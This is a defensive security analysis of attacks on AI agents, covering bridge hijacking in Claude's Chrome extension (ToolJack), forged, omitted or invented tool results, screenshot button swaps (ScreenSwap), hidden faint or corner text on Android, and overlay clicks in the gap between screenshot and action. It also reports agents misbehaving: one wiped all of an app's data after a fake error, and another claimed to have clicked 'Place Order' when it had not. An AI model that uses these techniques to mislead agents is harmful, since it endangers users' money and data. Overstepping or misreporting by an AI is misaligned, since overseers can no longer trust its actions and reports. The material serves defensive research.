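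A hostile program that can run scripts in a page could still use the same tools to deceive Claude indirectly, by changing the amount just before Claude reads it. The false figure would be in the real page, where the bookkeeper could see it. Hand doesn't report trying this, but it follows from what the tools can do.

To report a tab that doesn't exist, the attacker has to get between the agent and the real extension and answer the agent's requests. Preamble's ToolJack attack did this at the bridge.

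A configuration file may be all that determines which program connects the browser extension to the agent. *Claude In Chrome Troubleshooting*, a Trail of Bits guide for Mac users, describes an ordinary software conflict in which Claude's desktop application and Claude Code each install their own bridge program. The extension requests a bridge by name, and a configuration file determines which one starts. When the wrong one starts, Claude Code reports that the browser isn't connected, even though everything seems to be running. The guide's solution is to disable one of the two configuration files.

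Those files are in the user's own folders, where a process running as the same user can usually edit them. Their one protection is a list of the extensions that may use the bridge, described in *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (2026) by the Chinese security company Antiy. Claude's desktop application listed three of Anthropic's own extensions. The list keeps unlisted extensions from using the bridge, but it doesn't give a listed extension any evidence that the bridge is genuine.

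### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic has changed several things around this design, but the published record shows no fix for either of Hand's main findings. Anthropic's current documentation still describes a bridge program and, on Windows, a named pipe. Claude Code still takes its site permissions from the extension. Neither the documentation nor the changelog entries from 30 October to 10 November 2026 mention a check on which program connects to the pipe or a signature on stored approvals. Anthropic could have fixed the extension without announcing it, and only a new test would show whether it did.

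Some of the documented protections address other threats. The browser tools connect only if the extension and Claude Code are signed in to the same organisation. A coding project's settings files can't turn on the browser connection, so a downloaded project can't link Claude to the user's browser by itself. According to Antiy, Anthropic also added a switch for the desktop application's bridge configuration after complaints that the application installed it without asking.

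Anthropic now verifies a different kind of stored setting, the rules that companies can set for their employees' use of Claude Code. Each machine stores a local copy of these rules, and an October 2026 update made Claude Code refuse a copy that fails verification (Anthropic, 2026). This is close to what Hand recommended for site approvals.

Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes another safeguard. When Claude works without asking for approval at every step, a separate check compares important actions, such as submitting a form, with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. This could stop a planted instruction to email the firm's accounts to a stranger. It is less suited to catching an invoice altered from $1,200 to $2,100, because the bookkeeper did ask Claude to pay that supplier. Claude still asks before making a purchase, but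 this has the same weakness as confirming a payment on a second device.

### Tool servers and the agent runtime

A tool server needs no special position to return false data, because it produces the results. An attacker can take control of a genuine server or persuade the user to install a malicious one. The server can affect only its own tools, unless it also causes the model to misuse others.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) tested how seven MCP clients handle hostile instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads when it chooses a tool. Five clients did not check the descriptions before passing them to the model. Six of the clients ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the differences among those six came from the software around it. Some clients asked the user to approve each tool call,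 but the user had to scroll sideways to see all the data being sent.

Checking descriptions is worthwhile, but it doesn't protect against a server that has an honest description and returns a false bank balance. A tool server on the user's machine often runs as an ordinary process under the same user account, so a malicious one may also be able to attack the bridge and stored settings.

The agent runtime is the last program to handle data before it reaches the model, and the most valuable one for an attacker to control. It assembles the prompt, so the attacker can change the invoice, the purchase order and the bookkeeper's request together, leaving no mismatch for the model to notice. The bank's own list of approved payees would still work as a check, because it's on another machine.

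Sometimes an attacker wouldn't need to modify the runtime's code to change the agent's data. Claude Code supports hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points, such as after a tool call. Until November 2026, a hook in Anthropic's Cowork cloud sessions could replace the user's answer to a question from Claude. Anthropic changed this so that Claude reads the original answer and the original text of a plan.

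### Why one extension is weaker than a same-user process

Suppose the firm's purchase order is a file on the bookkeeper's computer. A malicious extension can change the invoice on the supplier's portal, but Chrome doesn't let it edit that file. If the agent compares the two documents, it finds $2,100 on the invoice and $1,200 on the purchase order. A process running as the same user can also change the file, and may be able to replace the bridge, so that both documents show $2,100.

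An extension also can't open the local channel that Hand used. Chrome lets an extension contact a program outside the browser only if that program's configuration lists the extension. A process running as the same user can connect directly and edit the stored approvals.

An extension can get around some of these limits by using the agent's abilities. ClaudeBleed let an extension with no permissions of its own use Claude to reach the user's email and files, though the approval step could still block this. Manifold Security rated the severity of the later click flaw 7.7 out of 10 when Claude asks before acting and 9.6 when the user has turned off that approval step.

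A browser extension is a weaker foothold than a same-user process, but it can be easier to get. A user can add one from Google's store in a few clicks, believing that it writes email replies. To get a same-user process, an attacker usually needs the user to run a hostile program, or needs a flaw in a program the user already runs. Without administrator rights, that process may not be able to read another program's memory, which ToolJack's attacker could do.

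## Replaced tool results and fabricated browser tabs

ToolJack's attacker needed access to the user's machine mainly to steal a login. The attacker then answered the agent's tool calls with false data.

### Replacing a result, step by step

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent whether any of the open tabs contain a bill that needs paying.

1. The model outputs a call for the list of open tabs, and the runtime sends it towards the browser extension.
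2. The attacker's program receives the call, which contains the tool's name, any arguments and an identifier. The attacker now knows what the agent is about to rely on.
3. The program returns a list of tabs in the usual format, with the matching identifier. One entry has the paper supplier's name and web address.
4. The model outputs a call for the text of that tab, and the program returns an invoice.
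5. If the agent looks up the supplier's bank details through the same tools, the program answers that call too, with the account number from the invoice.

*Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of attacker formally. It writes a tool call as $\tau = (\text{id}, \text{args}, r)$, where $r$ is the value the tool returns. The attacker keeps a history $H_t$ of all the target agent's calls and results up to step $t$, and can replace $r$ with a false value $r'$. The attacker can therefore tailor each false value to everything the agent has asked before. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker adds false information to a real result and keeps its legitimate appearance. This definition doesn't cover an invented tab, which has no real result behind it.

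An attacker can sometimes replace tool results without first gaining access to the system. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists an attack in which someone on the same Wi-Fi network as the client impersonates a remote tool server and changes its responses. This works only if the client connects without encryption or doesn't check the server's certificate.

### Four kinds of false answer

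The attacker can change one value and leave the rest unchanged, as with the invoice altered from $1,200 to $2,100. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a server returns "false" instead of "true" for a safety check.

A changed value can also affect later steps. In a test in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), the user asked which doors Emma could open. A hostile tool returned John's passkey as if it were Emma's. The agent used it to search the database. The search ran normally and returned a real list of doors, but they were John's. Inspecting the agent's code would have revealed nothing wrong. The test used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old, but a newer model couldn't tell from that result alone whose passkey it was either.

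Another option is to omit an item, which requires no false statement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EpiSEM-Bench* with tasks such as a payment of $42,800 where the approver may authorise only $30,000. They removed facts like that limit from every ordinary tool result, however often the agent looked, and left the rest unchanged.

GPT-6-Luna carried out a prohibited action in 3% of 300 tasks when all the facts were available, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 5%. When relevant facts were missing, the rates were 21% and 33%. This comparison overstates the effect of a single omission, because a task counted as failed if any of several tested omissions led to a prohibited action. On average, about 8% of the omissions led GPT-6-Luna to carry one out. Both models are the fast versions in their families, so larger ones may do better.

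Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents an audit tool that returned the missing facts on request. With it, all ten models tested took prohibited actions less often, and GPT-6-Luna's rate fell back to 3%. But the audit tool returned accurate information and was separate from the other tools. A program that controls all the agent's tools could also fake the audit tool's responses.

Omissions are hard to notice partly because they leave no text to cite. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that check clinical notes, which can cite a wrong dose on the page but not a missing allergy. Earlier research found that models detected omissions much better when a placeholder marked each gap, but an attacker has no reason to leave one.

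An attacker can also invent a whole source. Zhan and colleagues generated 4,281 fake academic papers for their tests and inserted fakes into a network of real citations, which agents explored by following references. GPT-5.2 opened at least one fake paper in 51% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 58% and Qwen3.5 in 99%. These figures measure how readily agents follow an invented trail, not whether they believe the papers. In tests on older models, agents entered the trail in 55% of runs when the fakes were convincing and 26% when they were obvious.

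The last form is a false error, which reports that a tool failed when it worked. An agent that wrongly believes it can't open the purchase order might pay the invoice without comparing the two, or turn to another source that the attacker controls. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tests a more aggressive version, in which the attacker uses the error message to tell the agent that the tool will work only after the agent follows the attacker's instruction.

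*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* reports a similar attack in which an error message led the agent to create an administrator account before running the user's query. The attack worked only on agents that write a whole program to call their tools and rewrite it after an error, not on conventional agents that call tools one at a time.

When a tool result contains no embedded instruction, incomplete data seems more likely than an error to mislead an agent. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) interfered with the same tool at the same point in each task and varied only what it returned. Agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 35% of runs when the tool returned a partial result and 16% when it returned a refusal. In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct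 figure was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues simulated accidental faults, whereas an attacker could choose exactly which rows to remove. Their four models were also small or are no longer among the strongest. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who wants to hide a line in a purchase order would do better to return a shortened copy than an error.

### ToolJack's attack chain

Jeremy McHugh of Preamble published ToolJack on 30 March 2026. It targeted Claude Desktop, which connected to Anthropic's Chrome extension through an online relay rather than the local channel that Hand examined.

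The attack starts with a process running under the user's account that can read the memory of the user's applications. Preamble calls this prerequisite substantial, and Anthropic considered it outside the threats that Claude Desktop defends against. The process steals a session token, the data that keeps a user logged in without retyping the password. McHugh could do this on both Windows and macOS without administrator rights and without triggering a visible prompt. This step is ordinary credential theft and would work much the same way without AI.

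McHugh then exchanged the stolen session for a token that gave access to the bridge. The bridge checked which user a token belonged to, but not which device it came from. A token stolen from one computer therefore worked for the Chrome extension on every device signed in to the same account. If the bookkeeper used one Claude account on a home laptop and an office computer, a malicious program on the laptop could reach the office browser.

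The next step was to receive Claude's tool calls. The bridge decides which connected device gets each call, and it relied on what Preamble describes as behavioural signals, without requiring cryptographic proof of a device's identity. McHugh's program was given priority over the real extension, so it received Claude's browser calls. The bridge itself kept running normally.

McHugh's program could now answer those calls. The bridge did not cryptographically check the contents of tool results, so it accepted false results sent in the same format and through the same logged-in channel as real ones. The program monitored the bridge and waited for the user to ask Claude something about the browser.

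### Four real tabs and two invented ones

In the demonstration, McHugh's program answered Claude's call for the tab list and its later calls for the text of the two invented tabs. Preamble illustrates the exchange with a page from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and one from the documentation for webpack, a programming tool.

| | The user's view | The agent's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
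| Open tabs | Four, all real | Two, both invented |
| Sources | The sites the user had opened | Stack Overflow and the webpack documentation |
| Page text | The real pages, unchanged | Text by the attacker, such as a thread with votes and user pictures |
| The four real tabs | Still open in the browser | Missing from the list |

The false list combined two of the four forms, since it invented two sources and omitted four real ones. Claude's answer to the user listed only the invented tabs. The attacker also placed instructions in the false pages, including some to run commands. Claude refused to run the commands, but the attack still corrupted its summaries and recommendations.

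Preamble writes that the victim gets no indicator of compromise. This seems too strong for the demonstration, because someone with four tabs open who receives a summary of two unfamiliar pages has a fairly obvious clue. The attack would be much harder to notice if the attacker kept all four real tabs in the list and changed the text of one. McHugh's test software could watch the victim's real tabs live, so an attacker could copy their titles.

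McHugh also found that the program could reduce the mismatch by opening blank tabs in the victim's browser without asking for consent. The user would see empty tabs, while Claude received full pages from trusted sites for those same tabs.

### What live control adds to a planted page

An attacker who plants text on a web page often doesn't know what the user will ask, which other pages the agent has read or whether it will check the planted claim elsewhere. ToolJack's attacker sees each browser call before answering it, so the program can leave the results unchanged when the user asks a casual question about the news and return false data only when the agent opens an invoice.

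The attacker can also support the first false result with later ones. Suppose the agent reads a forged notice that the supplier has changed banks. It might check the notice against the supplier's contact page. If the attacker has planted only the notice, that page still shows the old account details. An attacker who controls the browser tools can return a contact page with the new account number, and a forged email from the supplier if the agent opens the user's webmail.

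A remote attacker who wants to put false text on a bank's website has to find a flaw in the site or a field that accepts text from strangers, but a program that writes the tool result can label false text with the bank's address. The program can also fake private pages. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* explains that Claude shares the browser's logins, so a user would expect Claude to be able to read an account statement, and a false one wouldn't seem out of place.

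Experiments by Yan and colleagues give some idea of how much this flexibility helps an attacker. They built an attacker from a small language model that watched the tool calls of one agent in a team and tried to make the team fail. It could rewrite at most three results per task, so it had to decide when to act. To decide, it looked up similar attacks that had worked before and considered whether they suited the current call.

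On a shopping benchmark, a team of agents working as equals scored 61.6 without an attack. Four existing attack methods relied on fixed templates or worked only in particular settings. The best of them reduced the score to 46.9, and the adaptive attacker reduced it to 35.3. On a set of programming problems, the same team's success rate fell from 67.5% to 46.3% with the best existing method and to 38.6% with the adaptive one.

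Watching the calls probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the adaptive attacker had also trained on earlier attacks, including some on the same two benchmarks. The victims ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, so a stronger agent may resist better. But the experiment shows that a language model can write the false answers during the task, without a person writing each one.

An attacker who controls the browser's output live has to keep track of every page the agent has seen, and may make a mistake with each new question. A planted page stays consistent with the rest of its website without this effort. ToolJack's attacker also controlled only the browser tools, so the agent could still compare a false page with a file on the disk. Preamble's published examples of forged results cover tab lists and page text, which are easier to forge than a screenshot.

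### The strength of the evidence

The ToolJack findings come from one researcher, who tested one product on three devices he owned. Preamble, a security company with a commercial interest in the threat, hasn't released the source code. These limitations mainly affect what we can conclude about the attack's reliability, since a single clear demonstration is enough to show that an attack is possible. Preamble describes winning the bridge's routing as a race but doesn't report how often the program won it, or how often users noticed.

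As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism of the test. The Chrome extension left beta in August, after the test, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). Without a new test, it's unclear whether the online bridge still chooses between devices the same way.

In tests with their own software and models from several companies, Zhan and colleagues also found that agents will work from false but well-formed tool results, so the evidence for this doesn't depend on Claude's bridge. The only evidence that a program could take the real extension's place on the bridge is McHugh's account.

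*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) later demonstrated a related attack on Claude's Chrome extension, using false identifiers for page elements. The extension asked the user to approve the click, but the request named only the website, not which element Claude would click or why, so the user had little basis for refusing.

*ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) reports a problem that resembles ToolJack's use of one token across several devices. Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. A malicious browser extension that could control the claude.ai website could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer or another one signed in to the same account. The attacker could therefore command the agent rather than falsify its tool results. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, whose company sells protection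 against such attacks, argues that other Claude features share the design.

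## Altered screenshots and interface element trees

ToolJack forged text, but an attacker who can change an agent's screenshots can make the model click the wrong button, sometimes without adding any text to the screen.

### Why a click depends on the picture

Suppose the bookkeeper's accounting program shows two buttons under each invoice, "Hold" and "Pay". The bookkeeper tells the agent to hold an invoice that looks wrong. The runtime takes a screenshot, and the model finds "Hold" in it, 300 pixels from the left edge and 600 from the top. The model outputs click(300, 600), and the runtime moves the mouse there and clicks.

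The call click(300, 600) specifies only a point on the screen, so it could hold an invoice on one screen and delete a file on another. If the agent instead called a tool named "hold invoice", a firm could write a rule that lets the agent hold invoices but not pay them. Software that receives only coordinates can't apply such a rule because it has no information about what is at that point on the screen.

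Agents that click elements by reference code have a similar weakness. If an attacker swaps the names "Hold" and "Pay" in the element tree, a model that selects "Hold" outputs the code for the real "Pay" button.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, give this kind of error a formal definition. The model receives a picture of the screen, $s'$, which may differ from the real display. It intends to click one element, $e_{\text{perceived}}$, but the coordinates it outputs belong to another element on the real display, $e_{\text{actual}}$. A visual confused deputy event occurs when

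$$a = f_{\text{LLM}}(s') \quad \text{and} \quad e_{\text{actual}} \neq e_{\text{perceived}}$$

where $a$ is the click and $f_{\text{LLM}}$ is the model. The name refers to Hardy's confused deputy.

The definition of a visual confused deputy doesn't require an attacker. A model can misjudge where a button is in an accurate screenshot, or the screen can change after the screenshot is taken. The definition also covers only where the click lands. If an attacker alters a screenshot so that a $2,100 bill reads $1,200, the model may click "Pay" and hit the button it intended. The firm pays more than the screenshot showed, but this isn't a visual confused deputy event because the click landed in the right place.

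### ScreenSwap

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an attack called ScreenSwap. A company's security team uses an agent to process alerts on a dashboard. The agent's job includes acknowledging alerts but not resetting passwords, although the dashboard has a button for each. An attacker has taken control of the agent runtime through a malicious tool server. With invented coordinates, the attack works like this:

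1. The user asks the agent to check the latest alerts, and the runtime captures the screen. "Acknowledge Alert" is at (800, 300) and "Admin: Reset Credentials" is at (800, 500).
2. The compromised runtime cuts out the images of the two buttons and pastes each one where the other was.
3. The model receives the altered picture, finds "Acknowledge Alert" at (800, 500), and outputs click(800, 500).
4. The runtime clicks that point on the real display, where the reset button is.

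| Position | Real display | Picture the model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (800, 300) | Acknowledge Alert | Admin: Reset Credentials |
| (800, 500) | Admin: Reset Credentials | Acknowledge Alert |

The swap takes eight lines of image-editing code, plus about 30 to find the buttons. Both images come from the real dashboard, so the fonts and edges look right.

An attacker who controls the runtime could click the reset button without involving the model, but swapping the screenshot helps hide the attack. If the company later checks the log, it finds a picture with "Acknowledge Alert" at (800, 500), a click at the same coordinates, and matching reasoning about acknowledging an alert. Liu and colleagues point out that the log would reveal the swap only if it also contained a screenshot taken directly from the display. The technique would be more useful to an attacker who can change the picture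 but can't control the mouse.

The ScreenSwap demonstration tested only part of the attack scenario. It used a small dashboard on a virtual display and a script that swapped the buttons. The script then clicked the position of the reset button, and a dialog titled "Admin Action: Reset Credentials" opened. This confirms that a click on the false "Acknowledge Alert" reaches the privileged button. The demonstration never called a model, so it doesn't show how often a model would make that click.

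The paper also says the model cannot detect the swap, but it argues this rather than testing it. The argument is good for a single screenshot, because the model has nothing to compare it with. Over a longer task, the model might have an earlier, unaltered screenshot of the same dashboard, or an accessibility tree with the buttons' real positions. The dialog would appear in the next screenshot, so the attacker would also have to alter that one and get the agent to confirm the reset.

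### How often agents miss their target

Liu and colleagues argue that a victim would mistake ScreenSwap for ordinary agent error, because agents already miss their intended target in 56.7% of actions. They attribute this figure to *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of desktop tasks.

The 56.7% figure seems to be a misreading. Jia and colleagues measured how many tasks agents completed, not how many clicks hit the right element. Their best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 43.3% of tasks with up to 50 steps per task, which leaves 56.7% unfinished. An agent can fail a task without ever missing a button, for example by choosing the wrong menu or running out of steps.

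Current models also locate interface elements far more accurately than those of 2025. In *GroundingPI*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a named element in a screenshot of professional software. It scored 93.2%, compared with the 0.8% that Liu and colleagues cite for GPT-4o. It also scored 97.9% on ScreenSpot-V2, which has simpler screens, and 86.7% on OSWorld-G.

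Smaller open models are still much less accurate. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), three of them scored between 52.5% and 68.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, even with a method that helps them focus on the right part of the screen. Training and technique can make up some of the difference, since one 8-billion-parameter model reached 80.1% with a zooming method, according to a table of published results in *MHVF* (2026). A firm that runs a small model on its own computers should still expect it to click in the wrong place sometimes.

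More accurate clicking reduces accidental errors but doesn't protect against ScreenSwap. The attack depends on the model clicking exactly where the false label is, so it should work more reliably on an accurate model. However, when an agent rarely misclicks, a wrong click on a privileged button is harder to dismiss as a routine error.

### Changing the element tree as well

ScreenSwap changes only pixels, so an agent that also reads the accessibility tree could notice that the tree has "Admin: Reset Credentials" where the screenshot shows "Acknowledge Alert". An attacker who can change both the screenshot and the tree can remove this mismatch.

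In early experiments of this kind, described in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) inserted false pop-ups into screenshots and, for agents that used one, into the accessibility tree. Agents built on models from 2024 clicked the pop-ups in 86% of the steps where they appeared. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. But the pop-ups quoted a summary of the user's request, which an outside advertiser wouldn't normally know. When the attacker had to guess the request from the rest of the screen, the success rate fell by 61% in relative terms.

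*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) placed visible instructions in pop-ups, emails and chat messages across 306 test cases. On some platforms, the instructions deceived agents with control of a whole computer in up to 51% of cases and browser-only agents in up to 100%. Both studies used models that are now well out of date. A person watching the screen would probably have noticed the text.

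AgentHazard, a test framework for Android phones, made changes that were harder to spot. Its false text takes the place of a normal part of an app, such as a product description, instead of floating in a window above it. Liu, Li and colleagues built the framework for *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025). It uses an app to draw the false content over parts of other apps and a program to give the agent a matching element tree.

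The researchers ran seven phone agents through 58 tasks in eight apps. They counted how often an agent followed the false content, for example by clicking it or ending the task early. A bare "Click here!" worked in 10% of cases on average. Messages that a program generated by adding the user's goal worked in 25%, and messages written by people in 29%. The highest rate in these tests was 73%, for the agent Aria UI running on GPT-4o-mini, when the text encouraged it to stop.

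In one case, a user asked Aria UI, this time running on GPT-4o, to delete a single recipe from a cooking app. The screen falsely reported that the task was infeasible. The agent concluded that the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and cleared all of the app's data, which deleted every recipe. The false message contained no instruction to do this. An attacker who alters the screen may therefore cause unplanned damage, because the agent tries to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

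A separate test used saved screens from popular commercial apps and gave models the element tree, the screenshot, or both:

| Model | Element tree only | Screenshot only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 53% | 61% |

The figures are the share of cases where the model followed the false content. Giving the model a second view slightly raised this share, although a second view might be expected to help it catch a deception. The researchers suggest that the altered text confirmed what the model saw in the altered screenshot.

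When asked to look for suspicious content in screenshots, GPT-4o-mini flagged 98% of pop-ups but only 38% of AgentHazard's changes, and it wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered screens. Training a small model on examples of the attack helped somewhat compared with ordinary training on the same tasks. The model followed the false content in 33% of cases rather than 46%, though the rate was 28% before either kind of training.

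AgentHazard is only an indirect guide to what an attacker with a foothold could achieve. The researchers assumed that the phone and its apps are secure, and that the attacker is an outsider, such as a dishonest seller, who can change only the content that an app lets them publish. A foothold could let an attacker change buttons, bank balances and system messages too, which would probably make the deception more effective. However, the models tested are old, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

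### Replacing saved screenshots on Android

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker whose only foothold is a malicious Android app that the user has installed. The app can't modify the operating system or the agent, which runs on a PC and controls the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a connection designed for developers.

Four of the five open-source agents tested obtained each screenshot in two steps. The phone saved the picture to shared storage, and the PC then copied it. Between those steps, any app with permission to edit shared files could change the picture while the phone's screen stayed the same.

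The researchers timed the interval between the end of the first command and the start of the second over 100 trials. It averaged about 210 milliseconds and ranged from 50 to 500. Ordinary software delays left 50 to 100 milliseconds even when agents ran the two commands back to back. Mobile-Agent-v3 had the longest interval because its code deliberately paused for half a second. The malicious app checked for a new file every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so even the shortest interval was long enough.

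This interval comes before the model receives the picture, so the model has no chance to act on an honest one. (The observation-to-action gap comes later, between the capture and the click.)

The replacement worked in at least 19 of 20 trials on each of the four agents. A trial counted as a success if the model read a harmless line of added text or recognised an added icon. The trials therefore show that the model received the false picture and could interpret it, but they did not measure how often an agent would obey a hostile instruction in it. In a separate demonstration against one agent, AppAgent, the researchers combined several techniques and got an attacker's command to run on the connected PC.

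The fifth agent, MobA, sent the screenshot straight to the PC without saving a file on the phone, and the attack failed. This fix takes little effort and is effective against a malicious phone app. It wouldn't stop a program that controls the agent runtime on the PC, because the runtime handles the screenshot after it arrives.

Zhang and colleagues also found ways, without touching the file, to show the agent something the user can't see. An app can draw text over the whole screen at 2% opacity, which is too faint for people to notice. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all read such text in 20 out of 20 trials.

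Another method uses the phone's rounded corners. The screenshot is a full rectangle, so it includes pixels that the casing hides. For a corner of radius $R$, the hidden strip at a distance $y$ from the top edge has the width

$$w = R - \sqrt{R^2 - (R-y)^2}$$

The Google Pixel 4's screen corners have a radius of 132 pixels, so the strip is nearly 80 pixels wide at 12 pixels from the top. A short command fits there, and all five agents read text placed in the strip.

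In both cases the phone reports its screen contents accurately, so a check that the screenshot is authentic would pass. Before the model receives a screenshot, software can increase its contrast to expose faint text, or black out its corners.

### A guard that checks each click

Liu and colleagues propose a defence against wrong clicks in which a separate program checks each click before the runtime carries it out. They describe the program as essentially a dual-channel guard because it examines both the picture and the model's reasoning.

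The image channel cuts out a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the click. It converts the square into a list of numbers, $v$, and compares this with reference images of restricted buttons ($K^-$) and permitted ones ($K^+$). It flags the click if the closest match is a restricted button:

$$\max_{k \in K^-} \cos(v,k) > \max_{k \in K^+} \cos(v,k)$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which measures how alike two such lists are. The text channel does the same with the model's written reasoning and a set of reference descriptions, such as "reset all user credentials and passwords". In the basic version, the guard blocks the click if either channel flags it.

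The main test used 260 real screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, with one correct click and three wrong ones simulated on each. The best version of the guard caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong clicks caught with the share of blocked clicks that were wrong, was 0.915 out of 1. The image channel alone scored 0.889.

These figures would look worse in daily use, because three quarters of the clicks in the test were wrong. GPT-6 Astra's error rate on ScreenSpot-Pro is roughly 7%, or 70 wrong clicks in 1,000. At the same detection rates, the guard would block 61 of those wrong clicks and 104 of the 930 correct ones, so nearly two thirds of its alarms would be false.

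The image channel also relies on dangerous buttons looking dangerous, because its reference images show restricted buttons in red or with warning signs. In a test of 20 scenarios with plain grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the image channel caught none of the dangerous clicks, while the text channel caught all of them. But in those scenarios the reasoning openly stated a harmful purpose, such as sending stolen access keys to an outside server.

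When a swapped button deceives a model, the model's reasoning contains no harmful purpose for the text channel to flag. If the attacker exchanges "Hold" and "Pay" in the bookkeeper's program, for example, the model's reasoning is about holding an invoice. The image channel is unlikely to help either if both buttons are grey. The guard is therefore best suited to swaps that involve a visibly dangerous button, like the one in the ScreenSwap demonstration.

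The guard's decision depends on which screenshot it receives. It should block a click at (800, 500) if it sees the real display, which has the reset button there, but allow the click if it sees the altered screenshot, which shows "Acknowledge Alert" at the same point. Liu and colleagues treat the runtime as untrusted and put the guard outside it, but they don't specify where the guard gets its screenshot. In their tests, the guard correctly recognised the reset button at the click position, which suggests that they gave it the real screenshot. A guard that takes its screenshot from the compromised runtime would make the same mistake as the model.

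The guard therefore needs to capture the display itself, through software that the attacker doesn't control. It could then also run a simpler check, comparing the area around the click in its own picture with the same area in the picture the model received. This would reveal that "Hold" and "Pay" had been swapped, even though both buttons are grey, and it wouldn't need reference images. It would raise some false alarms when an animation or a notification changed that part of the screen between the two captures.

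## Changing the screen between observation and click

ScreenSwap gives the model a false picture of the screen. An attacker can also let the agent take an accurate screenshot, then change the real screen before the agent clicks. The model picks the right button for the screen it saw, but the click lands on something else.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and it has a long history in file handling. A program might check that a user has permission to read a file and then open that file by name a moment later. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to someone else's file between those two steps, the program opens that file instead. An agent that operates a screen has the same gap between taking a screenshot, which is the check, and clicking, which is the use.

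Ordinary tool calls can have the same flaw, for example when an agent reads a file and acts on its contents after they have changed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an early study of this flaw across 66 tasks. Three defences together reduced the share of runs with the flaw only from 12% to 8%.

### How long the gap is

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, defines the observation-to-action gap as the time between the screenshot and the click:

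$$\Delta = T_{\text{act}} - T_{\text{obs}}$$

Xu timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The gap between observation and click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. The agent spends most of that time sending the screenshot to the model and waiting for an answer.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent takes a screenshot at time 0, with the "Hold" button at (300, 600). One second later, a hostile program raises its own window over that point. The model is still working from the old screenshot, so at 6.51 seconds the runtime clicks (300, 600), and the attacker's window receives the click. Drawing a window takes a few hundredths of a second, and the attacker had 5.51 seconds to get it in place. Even on the fastest of Xu's tasks, the attacker would have had 2.18 seconds.

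Xu calls this a visual atomicity violation. The click position belongs to the intended element when the agent observes the screen ($T_{\text{obs}}$) but to an attacker-controlled element when the agent clicks ($T_{\text{act}}$). Unlike in ScreenSwap, the model interprets the screenshot correctly.

The gap also causes problems without an attacker. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, ran a newer model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, on 100 OSWorld tasks. In 17.4% of steps, the screen changed enough to invalidate the agent's action before the action arrived.

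### Three attacks on a desktop

Xu's attacker runs a program in the user's desktop session without administrator rights. The program can't change the agent's code, prompt or connection to the model. In each attack, it acts one second after the screenshot.

In one attack, the program covers part or all of the screen with a false notice. Full-screen overlays redirected 30 of Claude's 45 clicks. A banner in the corner redirected none, because it didn't cover the button Claude was aiming for. A warning box in the middle of the screen also redirected none, and in most of those trials Claude reported that it couldn't proceed.

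That last result is odd, since an overlay that appears after the screenshot shouldn't affect the model's answer. Xu's summary of the attacks also lists the overlays as visible when the agent took its screenshot. Claude may therefore have seen some of them, which makes these trials weaker evidence about timing.

In a cleaner test, Xu opened a mock shop's checkout page and kept a small window hidden until after Claude's screenshot. The window then rose above the browser and covered the "Place Order" button. It received all 45 of Claude's clicks, but Claude reported that it had clicked "Place Order". The window was labeled "Confirm Transfer $9,999" but only recorded the clicks.

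The same window caught 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's. Xu had placed the window, which was only 80 pixels high, where Claude usually clicked. Qwen3.6-plus clicked 5 to 20 pixels below it, so a taller window would probably have caught those clicks, and the 0% isn't a sign of resistance.

The remaining attack changes the web page itself, so the attacker needs a way to edit it, such as a malicious browser extension. A transparent layer covers the whole page, intercepts the click and submits the order form to the attacker's address, without changing how the page looks.

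| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-screen overlay | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Raised window | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
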